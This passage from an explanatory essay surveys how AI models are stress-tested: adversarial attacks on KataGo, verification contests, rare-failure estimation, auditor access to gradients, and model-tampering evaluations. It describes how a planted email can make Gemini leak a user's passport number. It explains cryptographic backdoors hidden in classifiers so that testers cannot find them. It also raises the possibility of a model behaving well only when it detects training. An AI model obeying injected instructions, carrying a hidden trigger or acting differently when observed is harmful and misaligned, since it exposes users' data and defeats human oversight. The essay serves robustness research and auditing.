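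Go is an extreme case because every move is a choice between separate points on the board and a game can last hundreds of moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. The winning program is not strong at Go in general. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late.

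The attack had more access to KataGo than an ordinary opponent does, but it didn't use KataGo's gradients. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any board position and read its outputs, which include a probability for each move. For an image classifier, this would be called score access. The attacking program used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves, and it learned from the results of its games through reinforcement learning. The researchers could have computed gradients, since KataGo's weights are public, but the attack worked without them.

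Using the strategy takes even less access than finding it. Wang and colleagues report that expert human players can learn it and beat KataGo without help from a computer. They also report that it wins some games against other strong Go programs that the attacker never trained against. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

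## What it means when a search finds nothing

Some of the defended Go programs withstood the original attack, but this turned out to be poor evidence that they were safe. How much a tester can conclude from an unsuccessful search depends mainly on how the tester chose the inputs. Random sampling lets the tester put a statistical bound on the failure rate, which a guided search does not allow. A tester who has the weights can sometimes prove that no failing input exists.

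### Random samples and the rule of three

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large log of user requests, runs the model on each, and finds no failure. If the model fails on a share p of the prompts in the log, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

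If each sample has probability p of showing a failure, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

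The rule requires independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. It also requires many samples when the bound is low: three million without a failure for a bound of one in a million. A bound of one in 1,000 requires far fewer, but still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily.

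The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, a change chosen by coin toss causes a failure with probability below one in 10¹³⁸⁹. A tester could try 3,000 such changes, see no failure and correctly report a rate below one in 1,000. But an attacker has no reason to choose changes at random, and a single step along the gradient would still make the system fail.

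### Why a guided search gives no such bound

In a guided search, each input depends on the results of earlier ones, so the inputs are not independent or typical of ordinary use. If the tester repeats the search from 3,000 independent random starting points without success, the rule of three does apply to the starting points, and it gives 95% confidence that the chance of one more start succeeding is below one in 1,000. But if the gradient is zero everywhere, that chance is zero even if many failing inputs exist.

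Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper limit, which a better search can lower. Results from VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks, show roughly how much a search can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two entrants that relied heavily on search. SobolBox treats each network as a closed box. SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent and then attempts a simple proof.

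One set of 1,080 problems involved a small network that classifies sentences, each represented by 30 numbers. At least 662 of the problems had a failing input. SuperSimple found one in all 662, and SobolBox found one in 203. Both tools ran on the same type of machine, with an average limit of about 20 seconds per problem.

SuperSimple's gradient search did much worse on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems with deliberately hidden failing inputs. It found no failing inputs, while the contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, found them for 45 of the problems. A tester who had run only SuperSimple's search would have seen no sign of those 45 failures.

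An unsuccessful search is better evidence of safety when the system has few inputs, because the search can cover more of the possibilities. SobolBox reports a network as safe if its search comes nowhere near a violation, a verdict its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers accepted 204 of these verdicts, all but one of them on networks with at most five inputs. They penalized two other answers, probably safe verdicts on problems where other tools found a failing input.

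### Proving that no failure exists

A tester who has the weights can calculate limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. The miniature network has h₁ = 3x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ and the margin m = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂, which is 0.5 at the input (1, 2). Suppose x₁ and x₂ may each change by up to 0.05. Then h₁ is at least 3 × 0.95 − 2.05 = 0.8, and h₂ is at most 1.05 + 2.05 = 3.1. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 3.1 = 0.05, so every permitted input passes, including untested ones.

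With a budget of 0.06, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.04, which settles nothing. The true minimum is 0.02. The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes a low x₁ when working out h₁ and a high x₁ when working out h₂. The tester can fix this by dividing the range of x₁ and treating each part separately:

| Range of x₁ | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.005 |
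| 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 to 1.06 | 0.32 |

All three limits are positive, so together they prove that no permitted input fails.

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the requirement or finds a failing input. Many complete verifiers keep dividing the problem until they have settled every part, a method called branch and bound. In networks that replace negative values with zero, one way to divide the problem is by whether a particular unit's value is positive or negative before this replacement.

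α,β-CROWN tracks how each value depends on the inputs instead of recording only its range, which gives tighter limits. It also uses gradients in the proof itself, to adjust the limits until they are as tight as possible.

A verifier can waste a lot of time trying to prove a property that is false, so several tools look for a failing input first. SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent, and NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs. Another tool, Agate, runs an attack and a proof attempt at the same time.

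### How large a network a verifier can handle

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 failing inputs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks.

| Network | Weights | Proved safe | Failing input found | Undecided |
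|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, classifies large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem. The limit for the transformer problems was 100 seconds, and their designers had removed the ones that were easy to prove. Transformers are also harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. Language models are transformers too, and one with seven billion weights is about 50 times as large as VGG-16.

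A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is doubtful. The organizers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a failing input, and the people who designed the problems had already removed nearly all cases with known failing inputs. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems.

Verifiers can contain bugs. α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the main part of the contest, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network could still fail on an input very close to the limit.

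Proofs set a lower bound on robust accuracy, and failing inputs set an upper bound. For one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of test images safe and ran out of time on 6.58%, so robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, it is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so either network could be the more robust one.

Developers trained these networks to make such proofs possible, which lowered their ordinary accuracy. The best one for a budget of 8/255 has a proven robust accuracy of 35.49% and classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The robust accuracy of the leader on RobustBench is about twice as high, but that figure is only an upper limit.

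### Estimating rates too small to sample

When a language model is too large to verify, a tester may settle for estimating how often it fails. Wu and Hilton compared four ways to do this in experiments on rare single tokens.

Two of the four use importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a prompt has two positions, each with 1,000 equally likely tokens, and only one pair of tokens causes the failure. The true failure rate is one in a million, so 65,536 ordinary samples would have about a 6% chance of including a failure. If the tester raises the probability of both tokens in that pair from 0.001 to 0.1, one sample in 100 fails on average. Each failure is then weighted by (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

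The tester doesn't know in advance which tokens are dangerous, so Wu and Hilton use gradients to estimate it. Their first method, ITGIS, draws the token at position i with a probability proportional to

pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

where pᵢ(x) is the token's ordinary probability and sᵢ(x) is its score, the average gradient of the target's raw score with respect to having token x at that position. The temperature T sets how strongly the scores count. If T is 1, a token that scores 3 higher than another becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it. The method draws 256 batches of 256 prompts and updates the scores after each batch.

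ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The second method, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, much as GCG does. It then accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes it visit dangerous prompts more often by a known factor.

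The other two methods, QLD and GLD, are forms of activation extrapolation and don't look for failing inputs. QLD records the model's last internal activations on 65,536 random prompts. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD counts how many would produce the target. The result is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. GLD, a simpler baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

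The table gives each method's average error on Wu and Hilton's measure, which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero at this budget, so the table shows the error of the best constant guess instead.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
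| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (gradients) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (gradients) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The gradient-guided methods did best on all three models, although their estimates were still often wrong by a large factor. The figures also somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester would not know these frequencies.

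Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A rate of one in a billion, for example, becomes nine steps of one in ten each. The method starts with a set of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When they weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when they weighted underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

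Both studies cover only single tokens and small models. Parulekar and Liu also describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) for estimating how often a model's complete answers to a fixed prompt are harmful. It steers the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects the estimate for the steering, as in importance sampling.

Sometimes it is easy to estimate how often a model produces a particular output, even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of how often that hash occurs.

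### Failures that no efficient search can find

A dishonest developer can use cryptography to hide a failure from testers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly adds a backdoor, which changes the decision when an application contains a hidden trigger, and sells approvals to customers.

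The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some amounts, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the decision. The firm holds the secret key, so it can sign any application and get it approved.

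The bank can't feasibly find even one application that sets off the backdoor. Any efficient search that could find one, with or without gradients, could also be used to forge signatures. This holds even if the bank has all the weights, although someone who studies them may notice that the classifier contains a signature check. The construction works for any classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

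The 3/n bound still holds for such a classifier on ordinary applications, since almost none of them contains a valid signature by chance, but it doesn't cover applications from customers who have paid the firm.

The second construction hides even the presence of the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works for random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers. The firm trains the network honestly but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the classification. Telling this network from a clean one is infeasible if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar construction for another one-layer network assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few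 of many variables, is hard.

Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and learn the second backdoor's secret. It is also unclear whether this backdoor would survive further training, which most neural networks go through after their weights are set at random.

Such backdoors also limit verifiers. A correct verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust. If it were also fast and could certify clean networks, it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. A fast, correct verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all clean networks of this type, even if they are robust.

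In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result to any neural network whose developer obfuscates it before release, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. They assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of this rewriting, and for language models they also assume a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Their constructions are theoretical. Draguns and colleagues (2024) instead set a language model's weights directly to create a trigger designed to resist gradient search.

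Recognizing a trigger when someone uses it is easier than finding one in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the full model and one suspicious input. If the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. For programs in general, indistinguishability obfuscation would make even this defence infeasible.

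A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is to average a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input, which works only if the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably weaken or remove backdoors in some settings with closed-box access alone. These methods work only for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

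### Could such a failure arise by accident?

In all these constructions, someone tampers with the weights, the random numbers or the program. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add examples to the training data and label them according to a secret rule. If training on 10,000 such examples produces a model that reliably recognizes the trigger, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples can train a working recognizer the same way. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to recover.

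Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with the proof. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew. When Kaneko used a rule based on a hard lattice problem, neither did better than chance.

Ordinary training also shapes a model through examples, so it seems unlikely to accidentally produce a trigger that is both reliable and as hard to recover as a signature. This inference goes beyond what Kaneko proves. In the proof, the defender also has examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown failure doesn't have.

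A search can miss accidental failures even when they are not cryptographically hard to find. In the GPT-2 test by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, gradient-guided searches missed most of the rare outputs, although nobody had hidden them.

Wu and Hilton also raise the possibility that, without any outside attacker, a model could behave well only when it detects signs that it is being trained. They suggest testing for this with a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might receive in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The estimate would have to be reliable at rates far below one in a billion, the rate for their rarest tokens.

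## Who can get gradients, and at what price

Proving that a network has no failing input requires its weights, and so does the kind of search that finds most failures in image classifiers. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download the weights of a published one. Customers, outside auditors and government evaluators usually have to test closed models without gradients.

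### What each tester can compute

A gradient search takes little compute for anyone who has the weights. *Claudini* allowed 100,000 TFLOPs for each attack on a model of 8 billion weights, which is about five minutes of work for one data-centre graphics chip.

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safety measures survive changes to a model's weights, puts the best open-weight models "only several months" behind closed ones. Outsiders can therefore run gradient searches on models nearly as capable as the leading closed ones. The results apply only to the open model searched, though, and the inputs that make it fail often don't transfer to other models.

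A customer of a closed model sends text and gets text back. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that attackers can often approximate these when the interface doesn't return them. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model. The company runs the backward pass on its own servers, so the customer gets the changed model but never sees a gradient.

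Companies have at times given outside auditors more access, including log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on custom data, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let the government institutes that test AI in the UK and the US examine several versions of the filters around their models. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator was publicly known to have tried white-box access, which includes gradients, on a closed model. Evaluators also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

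Governments may be able to demand more access than companies volunteer. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include access to models, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Where the backward pass breaks

Even a developer can't run a backward pass through a whole product. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the latest email. The model writes a command, a mail program returns the email, the model reads it and writes a summary, and a filter checks the result. The developer can compute gradients within each run of the model, but not through the steps between runs.

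The model writes whole tokens, and selecting a token blocks the gradient, as rounding does. GCG avoids this by taking the gradient of the probability of a fixed text. This works for a single answer to a known prompt, but if an assistant issues ten commands in a row, the tester doesn't know the later prompts until the earlier commands have run.

Tools and retrieval also break the gradient. A mail program has no gradient, and it may belong to another company. A document search often compares embeddings, which the developer can differentiate, but then selects the few closest documents, which blocks the gradient. Up to that selection step, the tester can still lower the margin by making a planted document more similar to the expected question.

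A filter's yes-or-no verdict is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide the search. But most filters compute a score first, and a developer can include that score in what the search optimizes. This is harder if the filter and the model split text into different tokens, because a gradient for one set of tokens doesn't directly apply to the other.

A backward pass also takes more memory than a forward pass. During a forward pass, the computer can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. For a model with 32 layers that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, storing one set of these numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, takes about 26 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Each layer produces more than ten such sets. A tester can store one set per layer and recompute the rest, which takes roughly as much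 computation as one extra forward pass. A company that trained the model already has machines that can do this, since training uses the same backward pass and needs extra memory for the gradients of the weights.

The software that runs a model for customers is often unsuitable for computing gradients. Engineers optimize it for forward passes, so many of its operations have no backward version, and it may round numbers inside the network more coarsely to save time. A developer would normally compute gradients with the training software, then run any input that causes a failure on the customer-facing software, because the two can behave slightly differently.

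### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

Google DeepMind has Gemini's weights, but its testers, Shi and colleagues, chose to search without gradients. They tested whether an outsider could plant an instruction in an email or calendar invitation that would make Gemini hand over the user's private data, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini writes a working command that contains the right data. The attacker doesn't know the user's earlier conversation, so the planted text has to work in many different conversations. The testers optimized the text on batches of invented conversations and tested it on others.

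They compared three searches:

- TAP has a language model rewrite the planted text and uses only Gemini's answers. Its score is the edit distance, the number of changes that would turn Gemini's answer into the wanted command. An answer with the right command but no passport number therefore scores better than an unrelated one.
- Actor-Critic has one model propose texts and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini gives to the wanted command.
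- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.

Beam Search is similar to GCG without the gradient. Shi and colleagues tried GCG in preliminary tests but dropped it because Beam Search was more efficient at producing texts that worked across many prompts. That fits the finding by Pandya and colleagues that random candidates did as well as gradient-ranked ones. Shi and colleagues also thought an attacker could realistically get access to outputs or probabilities.

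They assumed that Gemini had already fetched the malicious text, and they tested the model without the public product's extra guardrails. Retrieval and filters, which block a backward pass, therefore did not force them to work without gradients.

The table shows how often an attacker could steal a passport number using the best planted text from each search. Gemini 2.5 had extra training on attacks of this kind.

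| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP already succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0 without using gradients, so gradients could hardly have raised the success rate. An attacker could produce a highly successful text for less than $10.

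The results for Gemini 2.5 are harder to interpret. Beam Search almost stopped working, which could mean that few strings of random tokens still fool the model, or that the model's probabilities have become a poor guide to finding them. Shi and colleagues suspect something like the second explanation in their tests of added defences on Gemini 2.0, where text optimized against the undefended model did better than text optimized against the defended one in 8 of 24 comparisons. Because Shi and colleagues had stopped using GCG, they can't say whether a gradient search would have found strings for Gemini 2.5 that Beam Search missed.

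### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper and colleagues argue that closed-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, but only part of their case depends on gradient search. They point out that many closed-box attacks only estimate a gradient, or take one from another model, when an auditor with more access could compute it directly. For image classifiers, measurements of the resources used support this point.

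For language models, they concede that some closed-box methods are competitive, but argue that gradient searches find a different kind of failure, strings of gibberish that a closed-box search would be very unlikely to find. The Gemini tests weaken this argument, since Beam Search found such strings using only probabilities. An auditor with log-probabilities could do the same. The argument still holds against an audit that uses only natural-sounding prompts, as the tests of the safety-trained Qwen3-4B showed.

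Gradients are more clearly useful for attacks on activations, which, like embeddings, can change by small amounts. Casper and colleagues say that resistance to these attacks gives more assurance than resistance to attacks on the input. They also note that these attacks need less computation, because the backward pass doesn't have to reach the input.

They make a separate argument for reading activations. Queries alone can't rule out a failure, but understanding how a model works could provide evidence that it lacks some ability or tendency. They acknowledge that current methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled thorough analysis to large models. An auditor can do much of this work without searching for a failing input.

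Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues consider testing for this most important for models that a company will publish, that may leak, or that customers can fine-tune. An auditor can fine-tune a model through an interface that never returns a gradient. A company could therefore address much of their argument about language models by offering log-probabilities, activations and fine-tuning.

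### Tests that alter the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning and other attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced by eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input, including GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt, and six that tamper with the model. Two of these six perturb embeddings or activations, one removes some of the weights, and three fine-tune the model.

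The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

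With representation rerouting, the best input attack recovered 2 percentage points and the best tampering attack recovered 40. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, which is probably too little to teach a model the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. TAR resisted better, but it also left the model less able to write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack, and on 60 it did at least as well as a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. Che and colleagues warn that all their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and that others may behave differently.

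These results support fine-tuning more than gradient search, because GCG and AutoPrompt, two of the input attacks that recovered so little, both used gradients. Success after fine-tuning also doesn't show that some prompt would get the same knowledge out of the unaltered model. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, it shows what might happen after a leak but is only suggestive evidence of what might happen before then.

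### Secrets, costs and realistic attackers

Companies worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets, and a gradient can reveal more than an answer. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient gives an auditor nearly the whole model. An auditor can't recover a real network from one query, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to gradients and activations could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of it. Even log-probabilities can reveal details such as the size of a model's layers.

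However, an auditor can use a gradient without seeing it. A company could run the auditor's search program on its own servers and return only the failing inputs. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to be run on the real one. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor infer the weights.

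Auditors could also work at the company's offices, where they could have full access without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Contracts and legal duties of confidentiality, as in financial auditing, could add protection. The company's own staff may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit the company's staff.

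All this takes staff time, which is likely to cost more than the computing. Charnock and colleagues add that long evaluations can delay a release and that companies may lack people who know how to set up the safeguards. They suggest having a single contact person at the company and common standards so that each audit needs less negotiation. But if closed-box searches already find most failures in a company's language model, the company could reasonably question whether the extra expense is worthwhile.

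Another objection is that closed-box tests are more realistic because outside attackers don't have gradients either. This is a good reason to use closed-box tests to measure how much effort an attack takes today, but a weaker reason to search for failures without gradients, since a planted email works equally well however the attacker found the wording. Thousands of attackers may also keep trying for years, while an auditor may have a week. Gradients can make up for some of that difference where they speed up the search.

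The weights may also leak later, and anyone who obtains them can compute gradients and fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues compare testing with stronger attacks to designing buildings to bear several times their expected load.

An auditor could search on a surrogate instead, but even an earlier version of the same model can be a poor one. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts with planted texts optimized against Gemini 2.0 and tried them on Gemini 2.5. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But a new TAP search on Gemini 2.5 reached 94.6% in the calendar test. They write that without the new searches, they would have overestimated the model's resistance.

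### What rules and proposals ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

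The Code also requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), summarizes the Code's examples, which include fine-tuning, tools, prompt engineering and extra computing time for each answer, but not gradients.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to three standards in the Code:

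| Level | Main access to the model | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, including versions without safety training | Best practice |
| 2 | Adds log-probabilities and fine-tuning | State of the art |
| 3 | Adds gradients, activations and custom loss functions | More innovative |

The paper explicitly mentions gradients only at the highest level. It describes the first level as the minimum under the Code, so on this reading a company could comply without offering gradients. Charnock and colleagues think companies can achieve the second level today, and suggest the third when a model shows a large jump in ability or the decision to release it depends on the results. They add that the Code is open to interpretation and that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply.

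The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note that this requirement does not specify how an audit should work.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI. One of them, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from December 2026, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

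The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released an outline in November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the announcement, they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside checks on companies' work, but do not mention gradients or any particular type of model access. Evaluators inside a company could test a model without the weights leaving the building, which would answer part of the objection about leaks. They would still need permission to run a backward pass and enough time to use it.

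The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hiring auditors does not by itself give them permission to compute the models' gradients.
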